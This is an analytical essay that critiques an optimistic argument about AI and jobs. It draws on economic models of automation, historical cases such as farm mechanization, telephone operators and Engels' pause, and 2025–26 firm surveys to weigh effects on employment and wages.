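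In Restrepo's model, machines eventually enter all bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. Suppose people did all the care in the example above and the supply of compute grew tenfold. The number of briefs would grow while the amount of care stayed fixed. An extra hour of care would become valuable enough to justify moving some compute into it, and from then on the cost of compute would set the price of care.

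People can still work alongside the machines, but they earn only the value of the compute they save. In supplementary jobs that are not automated, they earn even less, because a higher wage would make the job worth automating. These jobs could last indefinitely without their pay rising as the economy grows.

Output keeps growing with compute while pay stays under the ceiling, so labor's share of income falls toward zero and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the compute. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. All human brains combined would then perform about 10^28 at most, while one estimate of the world's eventual computing capacity is 10^54.

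Even so, Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. If they didn't, some could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, workers must therefore earn at least that much. He notes that the argument breaks down if production depends on other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy.

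This conflicts less with Korinek and Suh's result than it seems to, because the two use different baselines. Restrepo compares pay with what workers would earn in an economy without compute, while Korinek and Suh measure the collapse from a peak that workers reached with the help of machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, pay after full automation equals pay with no automation. People could be better off than in a world without computers and still lose most of what they earned at the peak.

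Restrepo also expects the transition to depend on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough eliminates the jobs in a task all at once. Workers whose tasks machines can't yet do earn large wage premiums, then lose them when those tasks are automated.

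Neither model includes unemployment, because pay adjusts until everyone has work. The collapse they describe would create a low-paid underclass rather than the joblessness that George denies.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, does include unemployment, because displaced workers in its model have to search for jobs in other occupations. It covers only the years to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

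If the labor share fell that much, output per worker would have to rise by a third to keep average pay from falling. At the 15% annual growth the economy reaches in the extreme scenario, this would take about two years. Average pay could therefore stay level while a large share of office workers had no job.

### Are people like horses?

Susskind's comparison with horses, taken from Leontief, is a warning about relying on comparative advantage. Horses presumably kept some comparative advantage over engines, but their numbers still collapsed because their work no longer paid for their upkeep. Tabarrok thinks this won't happen to people.

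Tabarrok first argues that engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything, which made the two nearly perfect substitutes. AI's lead over people varies from task to task, so people can specialize. He points out that even workers with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other.

But he concedes that producing more does not guarantee higher pay, since the price of what people make may fall by more than their output rises. In the example above, AI's lead is much larger for briefs (100 times) than for care (10 times), but the carer may still earn 20 cents an hour.

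Tabarrok also argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology such as tractors. Food has become far cheaper, yet farmers still earn a living because machines let them grow much more. He expects people to move up similarly, to running research labs or companies staffed by AI. This describes the past well, but Susskind's objection applies, because machines may learn to run the labs too. Korinek and Suh would count management as another bundle of tasks.

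His best argument is that people own the machines and will spend some of the proceeds on things other people make, whereas little of the income from engines was spent on anything horses could provide. This difference is real, but it helps people without capital only if the owners want what those people can offer.

Tabarrok describes two ways he could be wrong. AI's intelligence might stall while robotics advances rapidly, producing machines that replace many workers without making the economy much richer. Or people might live mostly in virtual worlds and spend most of their money there on status goods that only AI can make.

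### Scarce compute, bottlenecks and the human touch

Optimists can reply that the ceiling on pay may stay high. A carer can earn $10 an hour as long as the computing power needed to do an hour of the same work costs $100. The price will stay that high if there is always a more valuable use for the computing power, such as designing drugs. When he wrote his paper, Restrepo put the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second. By the brain estimates he cites, that equals the capacity of only 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. The comparison is rough because AI may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

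Korinek and Suh treat this scarcity as temporary, though it may last a long time. When machines can first do a group of tasks, there isn't enough compute to replace all the people doing them. As firms add compute, pay falls. Once machines do all of those tasks, further investment raises pay for the remaining human work, and the high returns on compute disappear. Here too, pay recovers only if some human work remains.

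Better software also weakens the protection. If a compute-hour still cost $100 but could provide 1,000 hours of care instead of 10, a carer could charge at most 10 cents an hour. The cost of the machine's work limits what people can charge, and George agrees that cognition is getting much cheaper, so he can't easily rely on expensive AI to protect people's pay.

A better defense is Amodei's suggestion in May that the human part of a job will expand as AI does the rest. He linked this to Amdahl's law, the computer science principle that the slowest component limits the speed of a system. Lichtenberg traces the argument to the economists Alex Imas of the University of Chicago and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. Someone left with 10% of a job can complete ten times as much work, and someone left with 1% can complete a hundred times as much, so the human part becomes more valuable.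 But if AI does the whole job, the person has no work to do.

The high value of the work left to people also gives firms a strong reason to automate it. In Restrepo's model, people in bottleneck work earn a premium because firms want to automate that work and can't. The premium disappears once firms succeed, so bottlenecks protect pay permanently only if some of them can never be automated.

A lasting preference for human service could create such a bottleneck. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which society might keep for people even after machines could do them. A modest number of these jobs would be enough in their model. With their parameter values, if 10% of tasks stayed human forever, pay would eventually be about 27 times as high as under full automation. Everything else would become cheap and plentiful, so people would spend much of their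 income on the work that remained scarce. Tabarrok already sees this happening with Google, whose users spend little of what it saves them on Google itself and more on restaurant servers and health care.

That result assumes that customers hardly switch to machines even when human service costs many times as much. Restrepo doubts this. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". The diners in Susskind's story felt cheated by capsule coffee, but they weren't offered it at a fiftieth of the price, so their reaction doesn't show whether they would still prefer human service at such a large price difference.

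If customers would switch to machines at some price, their preference for people raises the limit on pay but doesn't remove it. For example, if they value an hour of a person's care as much as five hours of a machine's, the carer can charge $1 instead of 20 cents when a compute-hour costs $2. Korinek and Suh also expect some nostalgic jobs to disappear. It would be hard to keep human judges if AI judges were clearly fairer, and a robot priest might become indistinguishable from a human one.

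### The assumption that divides the two sides

The disagreement is mainly over whether some work that people badly want will always need a person, whatever a machine costs. If some does, and investment keeps pace with automation, pay can keep rising even when machines do 99% of all tasks. If none does, the cost of machine work eventually limits pay, however much the economy grows. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that the speed of AI progress is also critical, since pay may fall before machines can do everything.

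Growing demand doesn't settle this, since machines meet nearly all of it in both Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. Current pay doesn't settle it either, because in the example with ten machines per worker, pay rises until machines can do more than four-fifths of the tasks. A worker halfway to that point would see the same rising pay whether or not a collapse was coming.

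## What earlier technologies did to jobs

Under the heading "Luddite Fails", named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, George discusses tractors, electric motors, spreadsheets and online travel booking. He mainly asks whether the country as a whole ended up with enough jobs, and in each case it did. But total employment can recover even if the people who lost their jobs never earn as much again, and the recovery can take longer than a working life. George offers little evidence on either point, and some of his figures don't measure what he says they do.

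### From farms to offices

George writes that farming provided about a third of American jobs in the early twentieth century and about 2% by 2017. This is roughly right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Proportional employment in occupational categories, 1910 and 2000* lists farmers and farm laborers as 33% of workers in 1910 and 1.2% in 2000. It also shows which occupations grew.

| Occupation | Share of jobs in 1910 (%) | Share of jobs in 2000 (%) |
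|---|---|---|
| Farmers and farm laborers | 33.0 | 1.2 |
| Servants in private households | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Craft workers, machine operators and other laborers | 37.0 | 23.9 |
| Sales workers | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Other service workers | 3.5 | 13.0 |
| Clerical workers | 5.2 | 17.4 |
| Managers, officials and proprietors | 6.5 | 14.2 |
| Professional and technical workers | 4.4 | 23.3 |

The growing occupations gained about 51 percentage points in all, about three-quarters of it in clerical, managerial and professional work. People moved from physical work into mental work that tractors could not do.

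The tractor explains only part of the decline. At the start of the nineteenth century, about 70% of the American labor force worked on farms, according to Scientific American's *The Mechanization of Agriculture* (1982), so more than half of the decline came before tractors were common. The share of Americans living on farms fell in every decade from 1880 to 2000, but *Historical Statistics of the United States* shows that most of the drop in their number came after 1940. Until then, the share fell mainly because the rest of the population grew faster.

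Between 1910 and 2000, farming's share of jobs fell by about a third of a percentage point a year. At that pace, farming can shrink largely because farmers' children choose other work. The decline was faster at times. Torgerson (2003), in *In the Long Run*, dates the dramatic part to 1948–1970, when the American economy was booming, and finds farm employment fairly stable for the next 25 years. He also notes that income from other jobs kept some households in farming.

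George adds that farm output almost tripled. That figure matches the Department of Agriculture's estimate for 1948 to 2017, so it covers only the later part of the decline in farm jobs. It also shows that farming is a poor example of the Jevons paradox, since people did not want enough extra food to keep the farm workers employed. They spent the savings on other things, which took a lot of human labor to make in the twentieth century.

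### Electric motors

George writes that only 5% of American factories powered their machines with electricity in 1900, but that it supplied almost 80% of manufacturing power by 1930. The first figure is a share of factories, while the second is a share of power. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David uses the 5% figure for the share of factories' mechanical power that came from electric motors. In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), Warren Devine put that share at about half in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

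The switch from steam to electric power took decades because reorganizing a factory was harder than buying a motor. Owners at first used one large motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building around the flow of work.

George is right that productivity then grew much faster. He concludes that more productivity meant "more manufacturing", which is true of output but not of jobs. American manufacturing output grew by more than half during the 1920s, yet manufacturers employed about 10.7 million people in both 1919 and 1929. Carmakers hired many more workers as cars got cheaper, as George points out, but other factories cut about as many jobs. The jobs added during the decade were in shops, offices and services.

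The Great Depression makes it hard to tell how electrification affected employment after 1929. Unemployment reached about a quarter of the labor force in 1933, mostly for reasons unrelated to electrification.

### Bookkeepers and travel agents

George contradicts himself on spreadsheets. He writes that VisiCalc and Excel led to "an explosion of bookkeepers", then in the next sentence that the country lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million "financial analysts". The second claim is closer to the truth. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that the number of accounting clerks fell by 32% after computers took over routine office tasks.

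George gives no dates for his two figures. His "financial analysts" must include several other occupations, because BLS counts fewer than half a million people with that title nationwide, too few for an increase of 1.5 million. He may be including accountants, financial managers or management consultants. These occupations did grow, but so did the financial industry and the workforce. It is impossible to tell from the totals how much of the increase came from spreadsheets, or how many bookkeepers became analysts, a job that usually requires a degree.

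Torsten Slok made a more careful version of the argument on 7 May 2026. Lichtenberg reports him as saying that Excel made financial analysis and record-keeping affordable for many more businesses, so it did not reduce the need for accountants. That is plausible for accountants, but it leaves out the clerks.

Autor and Thompson found that wages rose by 39% for the clerks who kept their jobs, as the occupation became more specialized. The same technology made the job of inventory clerk easier to enter, so the number of inventory clerks grew by 175% and their wages fell by 13%. The number of jobs in an occupation is therefore a poor guide to how its workers fare, but George counts jobs in three of his four cases.

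Travel agents are the exception. George, citing Ernie Tedeschi, an economist at the payments company Stripe, reports that travel agency payrolls are about half of what they were in 2000. Weekly earnings at the agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. *The task is not the job*, a post on the economics blog Silicon Continent, gives the same earnings figures but puts the fall in employment at more than 60% from the peak. It attributes the rise in pay to a change in the work, as customers now book simple trips themselves and the remaining agents charge fees to plan expensive ones.

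Along with the internet, airline commission cuts and the pandemic also contributed to the decline. Alderson, a technology blogger, points out that American airlines cut agents' commissions sharply in 1995, when commissions made up 60% of the average agent's revenue. According to BLS, travel-arrangement firms employed 64,050 agents in May 2016, 46,810 in May 2020 and 31,310 in May 2021.

The timing of the pay rise also fits George's account badly. *Employed full time*, a data series on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED website, gives the median weekly pay of full-time travel agents.

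| Year | Median weekly pay of travel agents |
|---|---|
| 2000 | $495 |
| 2019 | $745 |
| 2025 | $1,106 |

From 2000 to 2019, as customers moved online, agents' pay rose by 50%. Consumer prices rose by almost as much, and median pay for all full-time workers rose by 59%, from $576 to $917, so the typical agent fell further behind other workers. Agents' pay then rose by 48% in the next six years, after the pandemic had driven many workers out of the industry. The pay series is volatile and has gaps, and it may not match Tedeschi's measure, which covers everyone who works at an agency. Still, much of the catch-up seems to have come after 2019.

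Some of the rise in average pay may not come from raises. If three agents in an office earn $600, $800 and $1,000 a week, their average pay is $800. If the lowest-paid agent loses her job, the average rises to $900, although nobody has had a raise.

George writes that the agents who left "found work elsewhere in the economy". His evidence is that about the same share of Americans have jobs as in 2000, after adjusting for aging. But he has no data on the former agents. Alderson puts the number of agents at 124,000 in 2000 and 65,000 in 2012. That drop of 59,000 is about 0.04% of American employment, so the national share would have barely changed even if none of them had worked again.

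### Shorter hours and new occupations

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes forecast a 15-hour work week. He also expected living standards in the richest countries to be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, and American income per person is already well inside that range. Working hours have fallen, but by less than he expected. According to historical estimates compiled by Our World in Data, the average American worker worked about 3,100 hours in 1870, 2,300 in 1929 and 1,750 in 2017. German workers averaged about 1,350 hours in 2017, or 26 a week over the whole year.

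People found new things to do, as George says, but they also took some of the time off, which he denies. This matters for his argument because shorter hours spread the work among more people. An employer who needs 230,000 hours of work a year needs 100 people if each works 2,300 hours, but about 131 if each works 1,750. Some of the jobs that replaced the lost ones therefore exist because people work less, which is what the campaigners for shorter hours wanted.

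George can still point to the total amount of paid work. Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis estimated in *A Century of Work and Leisure* (2009) that Americans of prime working age did about as much paid work per head in 2005 as in 1900, because women's hours rose as much as men's fell. Keynes did not foresee this, though he did foresee that machines would cause unemployment by saving labor faster than people found new uses for it, which he called a temporary phase.

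George claims that "the majority of new jobs created since 1940 didn't even exist in 1940". This misstates a finding from *New Frontiers* (2024) by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller. They tracked which job titles were added each decade to the index that the Census Bureau uses to classify the titles people write on their forms. They estimate that about 60% of people employed in 2018 worked in specialties added since 1940.

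A job title can be newer than the work it describes. "Sommelier" entered the index long after restaurants began employing people to choose wine. But the study is the best evidence for George's view that nobody can list the jobs of the future, and it supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's emphasis on new tasks.

The paper is less reassuring about what the new jobs are like and how fast they appear. Until 1980, most new work was in middle-paid factory and office occupations. Since then it has been mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in badly paid services. The paper also found that automation has reduced demand for labor more strongly in the last four decades than before, while the increase in demand from technologies that augment workers has not grown to match.

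If new specialties grew at a steady rate to reach 60% of employment over 78 years, they would account for only about 4% after the first five years. Amodei warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. If he were right, new occupations would have to grow much faster than they have since 1940 to replace those jobs.

### The telephone operators

The clearest evidence on what happens to displaced workers comes from telephone operators, whom George doesn't mention. In 1920 American telephone companies employed huge numbers of young women to connect calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the dominant company, was the country's largest employer. Over the next two decades it replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of its network and gave customers telephones with dials.

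*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares how young women's employment changed in places that had switched to dialing and places that had not. The comparison is possible because cities switched at different times, sometimes for no obvious reason. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. The study covers 2,845 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

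After a city switched to dial service, the number of telephone operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80%. The job had provided about 2% of employment for white, American-born women of that age, and because turnover was high, it may have been a first job for 10 to 15% of them. Yet young women who entered the labor market after the switch were just as likely to have jobs as those who entered before it. More of them became typists and secretaries, which paid about the same, and more became waitresses, which paid less. The youngest were the most likely to end up in restaurants.

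This strongly supports George, though with some uncertainty. The best estimate of the effect on employment is almost exactly zero, give or take about 0.8 percentage points. The lost operator jobs equaled only 0.7% of all the young women in the group, so Feigenbaum and Gross cannot quite rule out that no other jobs replaced them. They also found no sign that wages fell, though they could have missed a change of up to 10%.

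The women who were already operators fared worse. Women are hard to follow between censuses because many changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross linked the census records with family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch. They then compared operators with similar working women from the same neighborhoods, in places that did and did not switch.

Ten years later, women who had been operators after the age of 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job if their city had switched. Operators of all ages who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and on average their occupations paid about 5% less. These averages understate the loss for women who wanted a career, because many operators would have left work anyway.

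A 1933 government report covers 78 telephone operators in two cities over the year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had rehired 18 of them, and 33 had found work in other industries, including shops, offices and factories. The other 27, about a third, had neither been rehired nor found work in another industry. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and then earned less than before.

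Feigenbaum and Gross infer that the next group of young women got jobs because businesses found new work for them once so many were available. They saw little sign that dial telephones had created work directly, in repair shops or busier offices, and most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. But the recovery was weaker in manufacturing towns and during the Depression, when businesses had less reason to hire.

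The timing was also favorable. AT&T introduced the switches city by city, and *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) puts the whole process at nearly a century, starting from the invention of mechanical switching in the 1880s. No machine was taking over typing while the next generation of workers, who might earlier have become operators, were learning to type.

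More recent data show a similar pattern for workers who lose their jobs. According to Fortune (2026), Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels used four decades of records on individual Americans to study workers displaced by technology. AlgeriaTech's *The Math Behind 16,000 Monthly Job Losses* reports that the records cover more than 20,000 people. Over the ten years after losing a job, displaced workers' real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced. For someone who earned $50,000 before losing their job, that is a gap of almost $5,000 a year by the end of the decade.

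Mei and Rindels could not observe why each person lost a job. According to CHRO Association's *When Tech Replaces Jobs the Fallout Can Lasts Years*, they compared workers from shrinking occupations full of routine tasks with workers from steadier or growing ones. Trade may have shrunk some of the routine occupations, and workers in them might have had slower pay growth even if they had kept their jobs. The gap is therefore only an estimate of technology's effect. But it fits the operators' experience, and it comes from the bank whose estimates George uses to argue that augmentation outweighs substitution.

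### Sixty years of slow wages

The Luddites had better reason to complain than George's heading suggests. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period they lived through "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. Allen's 2009 paper of that name compared output per worker in Britain with real wages (wages adjusted for prices).

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
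|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

For sixty years, workers received little of the extra output from the new machines, and profits took a growing share of national income. A child who entered a cotton mill in 1790 could have worked until old age without seeing much improvement. Wages then grew faster than output for another sixty years, so both optimists and pessimists can find support in this history.

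Allen's explanation resembles the race between automation and investment in Korinek and Suh's model. The new technology needed a lot of capital, which was scarce, so profits rose. Factory owners used part of their profits to build more factories. Once there was enough capital, employers had to compete for workers, and wages rose. This rise in wages depended on the factories needing people to run them.

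Other historians dispute how long the pause lasted. Gregory Clark's wage series shows an earlier improvement than the one Allen used. Long wars with France and a population that roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840 also held wages down. Still, the period shows that wages do not automatically follow productivity, even without permanent mass unemployment. Britain's growing population mostly found work, but much of it was very badly paid, which is closer to the fear of an underclass than to the fear George answers.

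### What precedent can settle

The historical record supports George on total employment. In the American cases, machines eliminated most of the jobs in large occupations without leaving a permanently jobless population. Anyone who infers national unemployment from the collapse of one occupation has to explain why it did not follow the loss of farming and operator jobs.

But each machine did a narrow range of things. Tractors could not do office work, and telephone switches could not wait tables or take dictation. This mattered because, as the table of American occupations shows, most of the growth that made up for lost farm jobs was in clerical, managerial and professional jobs, which AI is aimed at first. George is right that displaced workers moved to other kinds of work, but he would also need to show that office workers have another large kind of work to move to.

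Some optimists state this condition openly. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Impact the Labor Market*, the bank's economist Joseph Briggs says there will be no permanent job loss "as long as we see history repeat itself" and technology creates new work for people. Korinek doubts that it will. He told the New York Times in February 2026 that if AI developers succeed in building AGI, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Lichtenberg contrasts this remark with George's essay. The two predictions are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about whether the historical pattern will continue.

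George's side can reasonably reply that people said this about earlier machines too. In 1964 a group of scientists, economists and activists warned President Lyndon Johnson, in a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*, that computers and automatic machines would produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labor. Leontief's comparison of workers with horses is also over forty years old. American employment has more than doubled since 1964.

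These failures are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they give little information about machines that can do much more than those of 1964. The machines of 1964 could do arithmetic and repeat fixed movements, but they could not read a contract or hold a conversation, so people kept a large advantage. The forecasters overestimated what those machines could do. History also contains no case of machines permanently replacing most human work, but both sides would expect this, because if it happens, it will be for the first time.

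A better reply is that people still overestimate what machines can take over, because they look at individual tasks instead of whole jobs. Silicon Continent cites a 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation. A decade later the United States had 1.6 million of them, and BLS expected their number to grow by another 5% by 2034 and the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6%. Recording a transaction is easy to separate from the rest of a clerk's job. An accountant also applies tax law to a particular client, signs audits that banks rely on, and takes the blame when something is wrong.

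The blog gives other reasons why one person may keep doing all of a job's tasks. Customers often bring problems nobody predicted, and managers at a Chinese customer service firm with two years' experience of AI said that constantly switching between the AI and a person would cost too much. Some tasks also help with others, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient.

Some of those reasons are likely to last longer than others. The burden of switching disappears if AI can handle the difficult calls too, and an AI with the patient's full record might not need the conversation. Legal responsibility is more durable, because a court can punish an accountant but has no established way to punish a program. But it protects fewer jobs than it seems to, because one accountant could sign for work that ten used to do. Whether the other nine keep their jobs would depend on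 how many more audits clients want.

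## What firms and executives report

George's evidence that AI has not reduced employment so far begins with three papers based on surveys of firms. The firms responded between November 2025 and February 2026, so their answers mostly cover the period when, by Andreessen's account, AI was not yet good enough to replace office workers.

George's most striking figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, mostly with the help of central banks. The survey asked whether AI had changed employment at the executive's own firm over the past three years. As George reports, more than 90% saw no impact. The share was 95% in Germany, 89% in both the United States and Britain, and 81% in Australia. The average effect was close to zero in all four countries.

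In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives at American companies, most of them chief financial officers. They found that AI had essentially no effect on total employment in 2025.

The third survey, by the US Census Bureau, is much larger. The bureau regularly questions a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, and it added detailed questions on AI for that winter. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. About 5% of those users said AI had increased or decreased their headcount. About 117,000 businesses answered, only around a tenth of those asked.

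These results are good evidence that AI had not caused large job losses at existing firms by the start of 2026. They are weaker evidence of what AI does once a firm relies on it, because most firms used it lightly, and a few chatbot subscriptions are unlikely to change how many people a firm employs. In a follow-up survey in March 2026, more than half of American firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI that year, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800 (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*).

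Researchers disagree on how many firms use AI. Yotzov and colleagues put the American figure at 78%, more than four times the Census Bureau's figure. TechInformed, a trade publication, attributes the gap partly to weighting by employment, since large employers adopt AI earlier and account for most jobs. But the Census figure rises only to 32% when weighted this way, so most of the gap must come from something else. For one thing, the surveys asked different questions. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies that included robotics and tools for making images, while the Census Bureau asked about use in the previous two weeks.

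### What the Census percentages count

George quotes the Census finding that 2.3% of AI-using firms said AI had increased their headcount and 2.0% said it had reduced it. These are percentages of firms, so they do not show that job gains and losses cancel out. Among 1,000 AI-using firms, 23 would have grown and 20 would have shrunk. If each growing firm hired two people and each shrinking firm cut ten, the group would have gained 46 jobs and lost 200. If each growing firm hired ten and each shrinking firm cut two, it would have gained 230 and lost 40.

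He also gives employment-weighted figures of 3.7% for increases and 2.4% for decreases. These are the shares of workers at AI-using firms whose employer grew or shrank because of AI, not the shares of jobs added or cut. If AI-using firms employ 100,000 people, the growing ones employ 3,700 and the shrinking ones 2,400. Growth of 1% at the first group would add 37 jobs, while a cut of 5% at the second would eliminate 120.

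George writes that the net effect of AI on hiring was positive in one case. He doesn't name the case, but he probably means the Census survey, because it is the only one of the three he quotes in which increases outnumber decreases. Its figures can't support that claim without the number of jobs each firm added or cut.

An earlier round of the survey, from the winter of 2023–24, gives a sense of the trend. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, reported these figures for it:

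| | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | About 5% | 18% |
| AI-using firms reporting an increase in headcount | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| AI-using firms reporting a decrease | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Increase, weighted by employment | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Decrease, weighted by employment | 1.2% | 2.4% |

AI users were slightly less likely to report a change in the second winter, but there were far more of them. As a share of all firms, those reporting a decrease rose from about 13 to 36 in 10,000. Some of that rise comes from a change of wording. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the question was broadened in November 2025 from producing goods or services to any business function. The employment-weighted figures roughly doubled, which suggests that larger employers had begun to report changes, though the earlier figures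 are imprecise.

George leaves out a less comforting result from the newer Census paper. Firms that used AI in more business functions, and invested more in their operations to do so, were more likely to report a decrease in employment. After Bonney and colleagues accounted for those differences, employees' use of AI for their own tasks had no clear link to job cuts. This is a correlation, and firms that were already cutting costs may have been more inclined to use AI. But 57% of AI-using firms used it in three functions or fewer, so the low number of decreases may partly reflect how little they had used it.

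### What firms expect next

George is right that firms' expectations lean toward losses, but he gives no numbers. In the four-country survey, 63% of executives expected AI to have no effect on employment at their firm over the next three years, 18% expected a cut of less than 5%, and 8% expected a larger one. That leaves about 11% who expected an increase.

On average, they expected a cut of 0.7%, which Yotzov and colleagues estimate would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. The average was 1.2% in the United States and 1.4% in Britain. The British figure had risen during 2025, from 0.8% in the spring.

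The average depends on how the researchers turned answers into numbers. They counted every cut of more than 5% as 7.5%, even if the executive expected a much larger one. If the 8% who expected such cuts meant 20% on average, the expected fall in employment would be about 1.7% instead of 0.7%. The method also caps large increases, so the true average could be higher or lower.

The American financial executives expected something similar. Their answers imply that AI would reduce employment by just under 0.4% in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs. More than half of the losses would be in skilled services such as health care, information and professional work. Large firms expected to cut staff by 0.7%, while small firms expected to grow a little.

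The March version of that paper, which George quotes, found "little evidence of near-term aggregate employment declines due to AI". Three weeks after his essay, Baslandze and colleagues issued a revision and wrote in its summary that companies on net anticipate small declines. Their estimate of 502,000 lost jobs did not change. A loss of that size would be hard to see in national statistics and is far from an apocalypse, but it does not support George's suggestion that AI is "more job-maker than job-taker".

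Most executives in later surveys still expected AI to have no effect, and the rest leaned toward expecting cuts. In March 2026, American executives expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next 12 months by 0.8% for workers with college degrees and 1.1% for those without, according to Barrero and colleagues. In a November survey of managers, nearly two-thirds expected no effect on hiring over two years, but far more expected to reduce entry-level hiring than to increase it (*Will AI Replace Juniors?*, 2026).

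Other polls from the autumn seem to conflict. International Business Times' *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI* (2026) covers a KPMG survey of 400 American chief executives in October. A month later, 56% of managers in a ResumeTemplates.com poll thought layoffs at their company were definite or probable in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026). Neither result isolates the effect of AI. A growing company can hire more people than last year but fewer than it would have without AI, and a company can lay off clerks while it recruits engineers.

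It is unclear how reliable these expectations are. The executives in the American and British panels have a good record of predicting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead. But the effect of a new technology is harder to predict, and one forecast in the Census surveys seems to have failed. Among firms that used AI or planned to use it, 6.5% expected in the winter of 2023–24 that it would increase their headcount within six months, and 6.1% expected a reduction. Two years later, the shares reporting an increase and a reduction were both still below 3%.

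Many companies also have no detailed plan to base a forecast on. *Only 11% of firms have fully planned for AI impact* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a survey of 775 leaders worldwide by the Conference Board, a business research group. Only 11% had fully built AI into their workforce planning. Another 34% were discussing AI's implications for their workforce but had not included them in any plan.

### What an executive can and cannot see

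To say how AI affected employment, an executive has to guess how many people the firm would have employed without AI, which is difficult even for someone who knows the firm well. The financial executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their answers about revenue and headcount implied only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the benefits may take time to show up in revenue. The executives may also have overestimated the benefits.

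Jobs that firms never fill are especially easy to miss. British executives who expected AI to reduce employment thought that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. Amodei's forecast also starts with positions left unfilled. If a team of ten loses two people and copes without replacing them, its manager may not think of that as a job loss caused by AI, since nobody was laid off.

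Surveys of individual firms also miss how one firm's use of AI affects jobs at its competitors. Suppose an accounting firm uses AI to lower its prices, wins clients from a rival and hires five people, while the rival lays off eight. The first firm reports an increase due to AI. The rival doesn't use AI, so the Census Bureau never asks it about AI's effect on headcount, and in another survey it might blame weak sales. Bonney and colleagues acknowledged in their earlier paper that they had not measured effects on competitors.

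Surveys also miss some job gains. They leave out firms that don't exist yet, and executives aren't asked to predict the jobs created when customers spend their savings elsewhere, an effect central to George's argument. Barrero and colleagues therefore consider their own estimates too pessimistic. They may be right, but they assume that human workers will meet this extra demand, the point on which economists disagree.

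Records of firms' spending and employment avoid some of these problems. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matches payments handled by the financial company Ramp to workforce data for 21,559 American firms. At the firms that spent most heavily on AI, employment grew by roughly 10% after adoption, and entry-level employment grew by 12%. Employment did not change significantly at firms that spent little.

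This looks like strong support for George, but the top group spent an average of only $33 a month per employee. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) questions whether so little spending could have caused so much hiring. The Ramp study tried to deal with this by comparing adopters with firms that adopted later. Still, a firm that is about to expand may buy new software and recruit staff at the same time. Some of the growth may also have come at the expense of rivals.

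### What managers say in public

George's finding that earnings calls mention augmentation eight times as often as substitution is weaker evidence than the surveys. Executives hold these calls to persuade investors that the company is doing well. A count of mentions also doesn't measure how many workers are affected. An executive might mention a new sales tool eight times and the closure of a call center with 2,000 workers once.

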